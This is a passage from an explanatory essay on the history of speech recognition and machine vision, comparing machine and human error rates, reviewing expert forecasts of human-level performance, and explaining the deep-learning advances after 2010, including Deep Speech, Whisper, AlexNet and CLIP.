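Chin-Hui Lee and I-Fan Chen later measured this dependence in more detail, in an experiment described in Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise*. They used newspaper sentences from a 1992 test with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and kept the acoustic model the same. With a trigram model, the recogniser got 5.1% of the words wrong. This rose to 7.4% with a model based on word pairs, to 32.8% with only the frequency of each word, and to 69.2% with no language model. The acoustic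 model could therefore do little alone. According to a note added later to the post, the settings for balancing the acoustic and language models made the experiment less than ideal for comparing machines with people.

The keyword test supports the same conclusion. The machine had to find 20 words, such as "card" and "visa", in conversations about credit cards, and it often mistook "car" or "far" for "card". Two people then listened to the clips the machine had picked out, along with the genuine keywords. With only a tenth of a second of extra sound on each side, too little to hear the neighbouring words, their judgements cut the miss rate from 31.1% to 12.8%. With two seconds on each side, it fell to 7.4%, and the lowest rate possible under the test's design was 7.2%.

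Context did help people, and they were also better than machines at using it. When guessing the next word of a written sentence, people were in effect choosing between no more than a third as many equally likely words as a trigram model was. A better language model would therefore have fixed only one of the machines' two weaknesses, their poorer use of context.

The frequencies that recognisers measured contained at least some of the missing information. In another study, six trained people read spelled-out words from spectrograms, which show the energy in each frequency over time, without hearing the audio. They got 9% of the letters wrong on average, and the best reader got 5% wrong, compared with 1.6% for listeners.

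### Noise, speed and attention

Background noise widened the gap. For the car noise test in the table, experimenters mixed newspaper sentences with noise recorded in a car at about 60 miles per hour. At the loudest noise setting, the speech had ten times the power of the noise. The machine's 12.8% error rate depended on a procedure that used a few seconds of the noise alone to adjust the acoustic model. Without it, error rates exceeded 40%. In a separate study with spoken digits, noise as powerful as the speech raised the machines' error rate from about 2% to almost 100%. The best adjustment for noise reduced this to 40%, while two human listeners stayed below 1%.

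Deshmukh, Duncan and colleagues report how people did on the car noise test in *Benchmarking Human Performance for Continuous Speech Recognition* (1996). Twelve college-educated Americans transcribed the sentences at four noise levels. After spelling corrections, they got 1.0% of the words wrong with no added noise and 1.1% at the loudest level. In most conditions, one wrong word changed the error rate by about 0.05 percentage points, so the difference means very little. Lippmann's human figures for car noise come from the same research group, so they don't independently confirm these results. But he also cites experiments from the 1960s in which listeners got less than 2% of words wrong in noise at least as loud.

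People did somewhat worse when the speaker talked fast, and one speaker with poor articulation was much harder to transcribe than the others. But many mistakes happened because listeners' attention wandered, and they left out an "and" or wrote "a" for "the". The task took two to five hours, and they had no incentive to do well. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore thought that attention span partly limited the listeners' accuracy, which would mean that the true gap between people and machines was even larger than the scores suggest.

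### The official tests

The US government had been testing recognisers regularly since the late 1980s, using harder material as the systems improved. The late 1998 test used radio and television news, which mixes newsreaders with interviews, telephone reports and background music. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports a lowest word error rate of 13.5%, down from 16.2% the year before. This part of the test had no limit on computing time, and the best system took about 2,000 times as long as the recording, or nearly three months for an hour of news. Among systems that had to finish within ten times the length of the recording, the lowest error rate was 16.1%.

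Telephone conversations were harder. In March 2000, NIST (2000) tested recognisers on calls containing about 43,000 words. The best single system, from Cambridge, got 25.4% of the words wrong and made at least one error in 65% of the utterances. The worst got 49.1% wrong. Combining the outputs of several systems reduced the lowest error rate only slightly, to 25.1%. The only system tested on Mandarin got 57.1% of the characters wrong.

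The average combines two kinds of call with very different error rates. According to Hain and colleagues, the Cambridge system got 19.3% of the words wrong in Switchboard calls, where strangers talked about a set topic, and 31.4% wrong in calls between family and friends, which tend to be more casual.

The best overall score in the autumn 1997 test had been 44.9%, according to ISIP, the speech research group at Mississippi State University, but much of the improvement since then came from easier recordings. When Hain and colleagues ran their 2000 system on the calls from the 1998 test, it got 35.0% of the words wrong, compared with 39.5% for their 1998 system. Two years of work had therefore removed only about one error in nine. They suggest that the 2000 calls had less background noise and that some contained fewer hesitations.

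These gains came from a long list of refinements rather than a new idea. The Cambridge system's error rate on the 2000 calls fell from 38.6% on the first pass to 25.4% with all the refinements. One stretched or squeezed the frequency scale to allow for the length of each speaker's vocal tract. Another adjusted the Gaussians to each voice, and the last step combined the outputs of four versions of the recogniser.

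Young, who worked in the same Cambridge department, was impressed by these results but doubted that the approach could keep improving indefinitely. The approach rested on three assumptions that everybody knew were false. The first was that, once the state is known, each 10-millisecond slice is independent of the ones before it, although the tongue can't jump between positions. The second was that words are strings of separate phones. That works for careful dictation but fails when "going to" becomes "gonna". Adding such pronunciations to the dictionary barely helped, because it made more words sound alike. The third was that the two preceding words are enough to predict the next. In "the warden with a limp locked the cell door", a trigram model has to predict "locked" from "a limp", when the useful clue is "warden".

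Researchers had tried to replace all three assumptions, with disappointing results. Young concluded that recognisers were heading towards a "local maximum", where any small change would make them worse, even if a very different design would work better. To find such a design, researchers might have to accept higher error rates for a while.

### Dictation and other uses

By around 2000, anyone could buy speech recognition software for a home computer. Until 1997, most dictation programs required a pause after every word. That summer, Dragon Systems released NaturallySpeaking, which accepted continuous speech. According to Live Science's *Speech Recognition Software Finally Works* (2007), users first had to read a set text aloud for about 45 minutes, and the program then got about 75% of words right, or two to three errors in a ten-word sentence.

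The programs improved quickly, but reviewers disagreed about how useful they were. The Los Angeles Times (December 1998) found that the new version of NaturallySpeaking made relatively few mistakes and was ready for general use. Deseret News' *ViaVoice is best bet for voice recognition* (2002) reported that most sentences needed manual corrections until the program had learned the user's voice, and that good typists were better off with a keyboard. Both reviews could be right, because even a low error rate affects many sentences. At 95% accuracy, which Live Science gives as typical of a new installation in 2007, more than half of all 15-word sentences would contain at least one error if errors occurred independently.

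Dictation was also unusually easy, with one known speaker, a microphone near the mouth and a cooperative user. In a 2000 slide, ISIP put the acceptable word error rate at below 10% and noted that recognisers typically did two to four times worse in the field than in official tests. By that standard, recognisers could not yet transcribe news broadcasts or telephone calls acceptably.

A poor transcript was still good enough for some uses, such as searching an archive of news broadcasts (Ellis, 1998). A story about an election in Nicaragua probably mentions the country several times, so a search can find it even if the recogniser misses the name once or twice.

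### Sounds other than speech

People can follow a conversation while the radio is on, and can tell that a bang was a cupboard door. Lippmann reports that most recognisers of the late 1990s couldn't even tell when a sound was not speech. Many high-performance systems might turn a brief everyday sound into a well-formed sentence, because their models contained only words and had to match every sound to a word. People therefore used them with a close or directional microphone, or with a button to press while talking. Broadcast news systems were somewhat better, and some could find and discard stretches of music or noise before transcribing the rest.

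Unknown words caused a similar problem. A recogniser could choose only from its own list, which had 54,537 entries in the Cambridge system, so it transcribed an unlisted surname as some other word or words. Few systems could detect that a word was new, and even fewer could learn what it meant. According to Lippmann, a high school graduate knows more than 160,000 words, counting compounds and derived forms, and must have learned about ten a day.

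Separating voices that overlap was still a research problem. The official telephone tests largely avoided it, because recognisers processed each side of a call separately. Researchers in computational auditory scene analysis were trying to make programs divide a mixture of sounds into its sources, as listeners do. Frequencies that start at the same moment, or belong to the same pitch, probably come from one source. Two people speaking at once usually differ in pitch, so a program can in principle assign each part of the sound to one of them. Lippmann described this work as preliminary, and few researchers had tested such programs objectively, so there are no error rates to compare with those for speech recognition.

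## When did people expect machines to match human perception?

In 1997, speech researchers' median forecast was that machines would transcribe speech as accurately as an average human transcriber by 2020. This was close to what happened, but by 2009 the field's median forecast had moved to 2035. Other forecasts were decades too early or too late.

There are two reasonable dates for scoring forecasts of when machines would match human speech recognition. In 2016 a Microsoft team claimed parity with humans on Switchboard, and in 2024 Patman and Chodroff reported that Whisper matched or outperformed native listeners in noise. Neither result covers the full range of everyday conditions, so the forecast errors below are approximate.

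### The Summer Vision Project

The best-known early plan for machine vision is *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966), a memo dated 7 July. In it, Papert proposed that summer workers at MIT build a significant part of a visual system. Their programs would divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe the shape and surface of each region, and finally name the objects by comparing them with a list of known ones.

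The July goal was to analyse scenes of balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap. Each face would have a single colour or texture, and the background would be plain. In August the group would move on to more complex backgrounds and objects with patterned surfaces, such as a cigarette pack with writing on it, and then to objects such as tools and cups.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told Turk that the memo described one specific project (*50 years of computer vision*, 2016). He said the group was not so naive as to expect undergraduates to solve object recognition in one summer, which is how people often tell the story. The memo's wording supports him, since its stated goal was only part of a system. An undergraduate, Gerald Sussman, led the work because the group wanted fresh eyes.

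Even so, the schedule was far too optimistic. MIT's block-copying robot later came close to the July goal, but recognizing cups took much longer. If Papert meant a few particular cups, the best systems could do something comparable by about 1995. Recognizing cups in general was still an unsolved problem at the 2003 workshop in Taormina, 37 years after he set the goal.

### Steady progress or a revolution?

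At a colloquium of the US National Academy of Sciences in early 1993, speech researchers argued about how far their systems were from human level. John Makhoul and Richard Schwartz reviewed the state of the art, and Fred Jelinek explained how to train hidden Markov models and search for the best sentence. Levinson, who introduced the session, asked the speakers how their best laboratory systems compared with people.

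Levinson writes in *Speech Recognition Technology* that the speakers and many others in the room answered that machines made only about ten times as many errors as people. They expected the machines that eventually closed this gap to be much like existing ones, and they thought the technology was ready to sell. Levinson thought machines were much further behind and that closing the gap would take a revolution in thinking. Only a few participants agreed with him.

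Makhoul had called recent progress a "paradigm shift", the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for a scientific revolution. Levinson compared it to astronomy before Newton. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre could predict the planets' positions more and more accurately by adding circles to their model, but it never explained what made the planets move. Levinson argued that speech researchers were likewise getting better at recognising words while ignoring what the speaker meant, and that a machine that understood the meaning would get the words as a by-product.

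Levinson also distrusted the tests. Some participants suggested that people might do little better than the best programs on a standard task about flight information. Levinson doubted this and said the task was unnatural for people because researchers had tailored it to what machines could do. He repeated the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's warning that someone who climbs a tree gets closer to the moon but can't reach it that way. Young expressed much the same worry in 2001 about a "local maximum".

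Levinson based his forecast on a general rule that experts tend to be too optimistic about a technology's near future and too pessimistic about its distant future. He therefore expected speech recognition to improve painfully slowly at first and to be a fragile product for special markets. He expected human-level speech recognition to be everywhere in 40 to 50 years, between 2033 and 2043.

The majority's estimate of a tenfold gap fits the figures Lippmann published four years later for Switchboard phone calls, but not his figures for easier material such as digits. The first parity claim for such calls was published 23 years after the estimate, and the majority was wrong about how the systems would be designed. Deep neural networks first replaced the Gaussian mixtures inside hidden Markov models, and later replaced the models themselves. Whisper, for example, has no hidden Markov models,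 pronunciation dictionary or trigram table.

That supports Levinson's view that the field needed a different approach, but not his view of what it should be. OpenAI trained Whisper on recordings paired with text, so the goal was still transcription, and anything the network learned about meaning was a by-product. Levinson's near-term forecast fits the mixed reviews of dictation software around 2000. His long-term forecast was too late, an error he had warned about.

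### Kurzweil's dates

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had developed commercial speech recognisers, expected much faster progress because he extrapolated from the exponential growth of computing. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he predicted that around 2000 there would be a portable computer for schoolchildren that could hold a high-quality spoken conversation and understand natural language. The speech software people could buy in 2000 was for dictation. Siri, which could answer spoken questions and make dinner reservations, came out as an iPhone app in February 2010 and was still far from general conversation.

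*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) predicted more precisely that by 2009 people would create most text by dictation, using software far more accurate than the human transcriptionists it had replaced. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded this "partially correct". He conceded that people did not dictate most text, but noted that dictation had just become popular on phones. He did not compare the software's accuracy with that of transcriptionists, although this was the bolder half of the forecast.

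Others saw little sign of progress at the time. The writer Robert Fortner, quoted in Econlib (2010), said the accuracy of speech recognition had "flat-lined in 2001", before reaching human levels. The forecast about dictation depended on people's habits as well as accuracy. Kling (2017), in *Reality vs. Kurzweil’s expectations*, found speech recognition on his phone worked quite well but was still too awkward for writing a blog.

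Kurzweil's record across all subjects depends heavily on who grades it. He rated 127 of his 147 forecasts for 2009 as correct or "essentially correct", a category for those he expected to come true within a couple of years. According to *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), an earlier assessment found the 2009 forecasts about evenly divided between right and wrong. Assessors judged more than half of his forecasts for 2019 strongly wrong.

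### Five surveys of speech researchers

The best evidence of what specialists expected comes from surveys at a speech recognition workshop organised by the IEEE, an engineering society. Every six years from 1997, Roger Moore and his colleagues asked attendees to give the year in which each of a list of possible events would happen, or to answer "never". *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) compares all five surveys. The table shows the answers for "Speech recognition accuracy equals that of the average (individual) human transcriber". The number of respondents is for each survey as a whole.

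| Survey | Respondents | Median year | Years ahead | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2020 | 23 | 9% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2030 | 27 | 19% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2035 | 26 | 19% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2030 | 15 | 4% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 | 0% |

In the twelve years from 1997 to 2009, the median predicted date moved fifteen years later. The other events on the list showed a similar pattern. Across the twelve original statements, the median prediction was 13 years ahead in 1997, 17 in 2003 and 19 in 2009. One respondent in 1997 answered every question with "in 10 years", and added that this had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for another 25. In 2009, people with long experience in the field were as optimistic as newcomers.

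Individual answers in 1997 ranged from that same year to 3001, and some were probably jokes. A single answer of 3001 is enough to make the mean about 13 years later, which helps to explain why *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) gives a mean of 2046 for a question with a median of 2020.

Respondents became more optimistic again in 2015. In an earlier paper with the same title, Moore and Marxer suggest that Siri and deep learning were the reason, and report that respondents mentioned companies already claiming human-level performance on particular tasks. By 2021 nobody answered "never". Only 21 people took part that year, so the small differences between the last two surveys mean little.

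The median forecast in 2021 was still nine years ahead, which is odd because Microsoft had claimed parity five years earlier. The statement doesn't specify which speech the machine has to transcribe. Respondents may have thought that Switchboard was too narrow a test, and that an average transcriber can also cope with a noisy meeting or a strong accent.

### What would replace the hidden Markov model?

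From 2003, survey respondents also estimated when most recognisers would have completely abandoned hidden Markov models. The median answer in 2003 was 2040, and 41% said "never". In 2009 the median was 2033, with 29% saying "never". In both 2015 and 2021 it was 2025, and the share saying "never" fell to 9% and then to zero. Respondents in 2003 expected most systems to keep trigram models and their relatives even longer, until 2100, and 47% thought these would never disappear.

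In 2003, only 19% of respondents thought that machines would never match a human transcriber, but 41% thought that most systems would never abandon hidden Markov models, the standard method. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth expected machines to reach human accuracy without most systems ever abandoning that method. The majority at the 1993 colloquium had expected much the same. Judging by the 2021 respondents' answers, the 2003 median date for abandoning hidden Markov models was 15 years too late.

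### The results that stayed private

The researchers at the 1997 workshop saw the results before they went home and found them surprisingly negative. They discussed how funding agencies might react and agreed not to publish the results. Moore published them in 2005, together with the 2003 results.

Most respondents answered the surveys anonymously, with 22% giving their names in 1997 and 4% in 2003. Their answers are therefore better evidence of what researchers expected than the forecasts published around that time. Researchers who depended on grants had a reason to keep their doubts private, so their published forecasts may well have been more optimistic than what they believed.

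The 1997 answers also allow a rough test of Levinson's rule. The near events came later than respondents had expected. They expected more than half of new PCs to have dictation software by 2000 and voice recognition to be common in homes by 2007, but the 2021 respondents put these events at 2020 and 2022. A more distant event, which had sounded far-fetched, seemed to be coming sooner. This was a ten-minute telephone conversation with a machine that the caller takes for a person. In 1997 the median forecast for it was 2050, and 30% said "never". In 2021 the median was 2030, and nobody said "never".

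Some forecasts failed for reasons unrelated to the machines' accuracy. In 1997, the median respondent expected booking flights by talking to a machine on the telephone to be the norm by 2007. In 2015, the median forecast was 2032, and 41% of respondents said it would never be the norm, because websites were easier to use.

### Scene understanding, and a wider survey

There is no comparable series of surveys for vision. The best-known statement from just before rapid progress began is an October 2012 blog post by Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. He discussed a photograph of a man weighing himself while Barack Obama, standing behind him, presses a foot on the scale and the people around them smile. To see why this is funny, a viewer has to know how scales work, realise that the man is unaware of the foot, and guess how he will react to the number. Karpathy concluded that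 computer vision was "really, really far away" from this kind of understanding.

He gave no date, so the accuracy of his prediction can't be measured exactly. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, its examples included an explanation of a joke photograph in which someone had plugged an outdated monitor cable into a phone. No system could do anything like this in 2012, although one chosen example doesn't show how reliably GPT-4 could do it. If "really, really far away" meant several decades, the prediction was too pessimistic.

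*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, describes a 2016 survey of AI researchers in general, not speech specialists. One question was when a machine would transcribe speech with a variety of accents, in a noisy place, as well as a typical person. The median answer was 7.8 years, or about 2024. A year earlier, the speech specialists had said 2030 for a statement that mentioned neither noise nor accents.

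### Too early or too late?

The table compares the dated forecasts with what happened. For speech accuracy, the errors are measured from 2016 and from 2024.

| Forecast | Made in | Expected date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papert: naming tools and cups | 1966 | August 1966 | About 30 years too early, or more |
| Kurzweil: spoken conversation with a computer | 1990 | About 2000 | At least 10 years too early |
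| Levinson: human-level recognition everywhere | 1993 | 2033–2043 | 9 to 27 years too late |
| Speech researchers: equal to average transcriber | 1997 | 2020 | At most 4 years either way |
| Kurzweil: far more accurate than transcriptionists | 1999 | 2009 | At least 7 to 15 years too early |
| Speech researchers: equal to average transcriber | 2003 | 2030 | 6 to 14 years too late |
| Speech researchers: equal to average transcriber | 2009 | 2035 | 11 to 19 years too late |
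| Speech researchers: equal to average transcriber | 2015 and 2021 | 2030 | 6 to 14 years too late |
| AI researchers: accented speech in noise | 2016 | About 2024 | Roughly right |

The specialists made their least accurate forecast in 2009, shortly before error rates began to fall quickly. Their first forecast was the most accurate, but this is weak evidence of foresight, because the individual answers were spread over a thousand years and the same community made less accurate forecasts later, when it had more information.

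These errors also depend on what "human level" means. If it means doing as well as an average transcriber on any recording, in any accent and with several people talking at once, machines may have reached it after 2024 or may not have reached it yet. If they reached it in 2030, the speech researchers of 2003, 2015 and 2021 would have been exactly right, and those of 1997 would have predicted it ten years too early.

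## What made the error rates fall after 2010?

Error rates in speech recognition and machine vision fell quickly after 2010 because researchers began to train deep neural networks on far more examples, using graphics processors fast enough to do it in days. Many of the basic designs were about 20 years old. Speech researchers switched to deep networks slightly earlier than vision researchers, and at first they changed only one part of the recognisers used in 2000.

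### A network inside the old recogniser

Deep neural networks replaced the mixture of Gaussians, which scored how well a slice of sound fitted each state of a hidden Markov model. The Markov models, the pronouncing dictionary and the trigram model stayed. In the new arrangement, which Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) describe in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, the network typically receives a slice together with its five neighbours on each side and outputs a probability for every state.

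The network outputs the probability of each state given the sound, but the Markov model uses the probability of the sound given each state. The program therefore divides each output by that state's share of the training slices. If the network gives 0.3 to a common vowel state that makes up 3% of the slices, and 0.2 to a rarer state that makes up 0.5%, the scores are 10 and 40, so the rarer state fits the sound better.

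To train the network, researchers needed the correct state for every slice, but 309 hours of telephone calls contain about 111 million slices, too many to label by hand. They ran an old Gaussian recogniser over the recordings and their transcripts to find the most likely state for each slice, and used those states as labels.

*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reports that this method reduced the word error rate on one set of telephone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%. Hinton and colleagues also give results for the Switchboard calls from the official 2000 test, on which the Cambridge recogniser had got 19.3% of the words wrong.

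| Acoustic model | Hours of training speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 309 | 23.6% |
| Network with one middle layer, no neighbouring slices | 309 | 26.0% |
| Network with one middle layer, 11 slices | 309 | 22.4% |
| Network with seven middle layers | 309 | 17.1% |
| The same, with better state labels and the least important weights removed | 309 | 16.1% |
| Gaussian mixtures, adapted to each speaker, several passes | 2,000 | 17.1% |

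A network with one middle layer did worse than the Gaussians until it received the neighbouring slices. Using more layers then helped more than adding those slices had, even though the shallow and deep networks both had about 45 million weights. The old method had been improving slowly. The system in the last row used more than seven times as much training speech as the Cambridge system, but its error rate on the same calls was only about two percentage points lower.

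Hinton and colleagues explain why Gaussians are a poor fit for speech. The surface of a sphere is easy to describe with a centre and a radius, but covering it with Gaussians takes a very large number of them. Speech is similar, because the mouth and throat can move in relatively few ways, although hundreds of measurements represent the resulting sound. Also, only the few slices near a Gaussian affect it, whereas a large share of the training slices affects each weight in a network. The wider window weakens the first false assumption Young listed, that each slice is independent of the ones before it.

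The size of the gain varied. Neural networks made a third fewer errors than Gaussians on the telephone calls that Seide and colleagues tested, but only 7% fewer on broadcast news and 9% fewer on YouTube videos, where they still got 47.6% of the words wrong.

Researchers had tried networks with one middle layer for the same job two decades earlier, but they lacked the hardware and training methods for deep ones. Interest revived after Hinton and others found that they could first train the layers one at a time, without labels, to model the structure of the sound. This "pretraining" turned out to matter less than people had thought. On Switchboard it lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point, and choosing the initial random weights carefully gave much of the same benefit. Graphics processors, which sped up training by a factor of 10 to 100, mattered more.

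### From sound to letters

The next step was to remove the hidden Markov model. In *Deep Speech*, Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014) at the Chinese company Baidu trained a network to turn sound into letters without a pronunciation dictionary or phones (individual speech sounds). It got 16.0% of the words wrong on the full telephone test of 2000, compared with 25.4% for the best single system originally tested.

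A recording has many more slices than its transcript has letters, so the network needs a way to line them up. For each slice, it outputs a probability for every letter, the space, the apostrophe and a "blank". To read off the text, the program merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks. If an underscore stands for the blank, `nnoo_on` becomes "noon". Without the blank, the o's would merge into one.

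Many strings reduce to the same word. For a recording three slices long, five strings reduce to "no": `nno`, `noo`, `_no`, `n_o` and `no_`. During training, the program adds up the probabilities of all the strings that reduce to the correct word and adjusts the weights to increase the total. Training doesn't require knowing which slice contains which letter, so it no longer needs the old recogniser to label the slices.

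*Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) describes Baidu's next version, which had 11 layers. Most were recurrent, which means they pass information from each slice of audio to the next, and in this system they did so in both directions. The system still used a separate language model, so it had not replaced every part of the old design.

Amodei and colleagues also measured how much the amount of training speech mattered. They trained the same network on random samples of their data and tested it on mostly read speech. It got 29.2% of the words wrong with 120 hours of training speech, 13.8% with 1,200 hours, and 8.5% with 12,000 hours. On a noisy version of the test, the error rate fell from 51.0% to 13.6%. Increasing the number of weights in the network from 18 million to 100 million also lowered the error rate, from 10.6% to 7.8%. Training one such system would have taken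 three to six weeks on a single graphics processor. Baidu used up to 16 at once and finished in three to five days, which let its researchers try many more designs.

### Whisper and 680,000 hours of audio

Speech with accurate transcripts is expensive, and a typical academic collection had about 1,000 hours of it. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). Researchers call this weak supervision because the transcripts may be wrong.

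Some of the transcripts were bad enough to harm training. Many came from other speech recognisers, and a network trained on those would learn to imitate their mistakes. OpenAI therefore removed transcripts that showed signs of machine transcription, such as text entirely in capitals or without commas. A program also checked that the recording and the transcript were in the same language. After training a first model, the researchers inspected the sources where it made the most errors, and found transcripts that covered only part of the recording or were not aligned with it in time.

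Whisper used an ordinary design so that the results would show the effect of the data. It is a transformer, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer updates the numbers for each position in a sequence using a weighted average of the numbers at other positions, with weights computed from the content. In Young's example of the warden with a limp, a transformer can give "warden" a large weight when predicting "locked".

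One half of Whisper processes 30 seconds of sound, and the other half writes the transcript piece by piece, predicting each piece from the sound and the text so far. The second half therefore also works as a language model. As a side effect, early versions learned to add speakers' names, because many transcripts on the internet include them, but the names were nearly always wrong. A short round of extra training on transcripts without names fixed this.

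The main benefit of the web audio was its variety. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with networks trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. Those networks could match a person on LibriSpeech but made roughly twice as many errors as a person on other recordings. Whisper did well on many standard tests without training on their recordings. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) concludes that a large, varied dataset can replace a carefully prepared one. That seems right in that the transcripts didn't need to be perfect, but OpenAI still put considerable work into removing bad ones.

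OpenAI later relaxed its rule against training Whisper on machine-generated transcripts. It trained a 2023 version on about five million hours of audio, and an earlier Whisper model had transcribed four million of them.

### What a convolution computes

In vision, the network that changed the field was a convolutional one, like LeCun's cheque reader. A convolution can be worked out by hand on a small image. Here the numbers on the left are the brightness of 15 pixels, with a dark area next to a bright one, and the small grid on the right contains the weights:

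```
1  1  9  9  9          -1  1
1  1  9  9  9          -1  1
1  1  9  9  9
```

The program places the grid on the top left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it, and adds up the results: −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. One step to the right, the sum is −1 + 9 − 1 + 9 = 16. After covering every position, it has a map that is large only at the vertical edge:

```
0  16  0  0
0  16  0  0
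```

The next step, called pooling, shrinks the map by keeping only the largest number in each two-by-two block, which leaves `16 0`. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, each row of the map becomes `16 0 0 0`, but the pooled result is still `16 0`. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the pooled result changes to `0 16`. A second round of pooling turns both results into a single 16.

Each further layer makes the output less sensitive to the exact position of the edge. Pooling alone would eventually discard the arrangement of the parts, which a network needs to distinguish a chair from a pile of planks. The convolutions between rounds of pooling preserve some of that arrangement by combining edges into corners, and corners into larger parts such as a chair leg.

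### AlexNet

The annual ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, supplied about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories. The first two winners used hand-designed local features, similar to those in Lowe's SIFT. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet.

| Year | Winner | Layers with weights | Top-5 error |
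|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and University of Illinois | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 8 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 8 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 22 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 152 | 3.6% |

AlexNet, trained with some additional images, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the second-placed team. The best error rate in 2015 was lower than the 5.1% of one practised human labeller.

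AlexNet resembled LeCun's network of 1998 but had about 60 million weights instead of 60,000. Its makers trained it on two graphics cards for five or six days. Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland had already used graphics cards to train convolutional networks, which won smaller image contests in 2011.

Several techniques made such a large network trainable, including a change in how each unit computes its output. Older networks often passed each unit's sum through an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than 1/4. Training works backwards from the output and multiplies these slopes together to calculate how much to correct the weights, so over eight layers the correction can shrink by a factor of 65,536 unless large weights compensate. AlexNet's units output zero for a negative sum and the sum itself for a positive one, so the slope is 1 whenever a unit is active.

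The other danger was that a network with 60 million weights could memorise the training photographs. To reduce this risk, the Toronto group trained it on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph. They also used a technique called dropout, which switched off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step so that the network couldn't depend on a few particular units.

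Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that increasing an ordinary network from 18 layers to 34 made it less accurate, even on the training images. In their ResNet, each small group of layers computes only a correction, which the network adds to that group's input. Where no correction is useful, the group can output one near zero, so extra layers do less harm.

### Learning from captions

A network trained on ImageNet can choose only from its 1,000 categories. The panels at the 2003 workshop in Taormina had complained that adding a category might mean retraining the whole system. In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP largely avoided this problem by learning from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the internet.

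CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, which each turn their input into a list of numbers of the same length. The program calculates how similar each image's list is to each text's list. Suppose a training batch contains three images with their captions, and the first image has similarity scores of 4 with its own caption and 2 and 1 with the others. The program converts the scores into probabilities:

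p(own caption) = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e¹) ≈ 0.84

Training adjusts both networks to raise this probability for every image, and also to raise the probability of picking the right image for each caption. Real batches contained more than 32,000 pairs, so many of the wrong captions were nearly right.

CLIP can recognise a new category once a user describes it in words. It compares a photograph with sentences such as "a photo of a chair" and "a photo of a table" and picks the most similar. It got about 76% of ImageNet photographs right on its first guess, as many as an early ResNet, without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images.

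Further training on ImageNet's photographs raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 percentage points because the model learned the peculiarities of those photographs. Radford and colleagues note that its average accuracy on the same objects in seven other collections did not improve.

### From patches to sentences

CLIP can choose which of several sentences best matches an image, but it can't write one. A vision-language model can, because it converts the image into a form that a language model can process like text.

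The model first cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch consists of 768 numbers, one for each of the three colours in each of its 256 pixels. The model multiplies these numbers by a table of learned weights to get a new list of numbers, called a token, and adds information about the patch's position. A transformer then updates each token using the others, so the token for a patch of brown wood can reflect whether the wood is part of a chair or a floor.

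Finally, another small set of learned weights converts the tokens to the format the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model receives the image tokens along with the user's question and writes its answer one piece at a time. Large images take a lot of computation to process this way, because doubling both the width and the height quadruples the number of tokens.

### Ideas, data or computing power?

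In 2022 Karpathy rebuilt a network that LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. It had fewer than 10,000 weights and was trained on 7,291 images. His version misread 82 of 2,007 test digits. With modern techniques, including dropout and training images shifted by a pixel, it misread 32. With nearly seven times as many training images but no modern techniques, it misread 54, and with both it misread 24.

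Ideas therefore helped more than data here, but their effect can't be fully separated from that of data and computing power. Shifting the images is a way of making more data, and the improved version needed almost four times as much training, which would have taken nearly 12 days instead of three on the 1989 workstation. Karpathy's laptop ran the original training in 90 seconds. He also tried a miniature transformer of about the same size, but it couldn't match the convolutional network, so at least one modern idea didn't help at the scale of 1989.

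Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, tried to divide the credit for progress on ImageNet. They fitted a formula to the results of more than a hundred models:

accuracy ≈ σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C increases with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, and D with the logarithm of the number of training images. Both also increase with the year of publication, a proxy for better algorithms. For AlexNet, the fitted values are about 0.71 for C and 0.86 for D, which multiply to 61% correct on the first guess. Unlimited computing power would raise C to 1, but accuracy would not exceed 86% without more images or better algorithms.

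Because the factors multiply, the credit for each depends on the order in which they improve. Suppose a model gets 60% right. Better algorithms alone would raise this to 70%, more computing power alone to 68%, and both together to 85%. The algorithms add 10 points if they come first and 17 if they come second. Erdil and Besiroglu average over all possible orders, which here would give the algorithms 13.5 points and computing power 11.5.

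| Progress | Algorithms | Computing power | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
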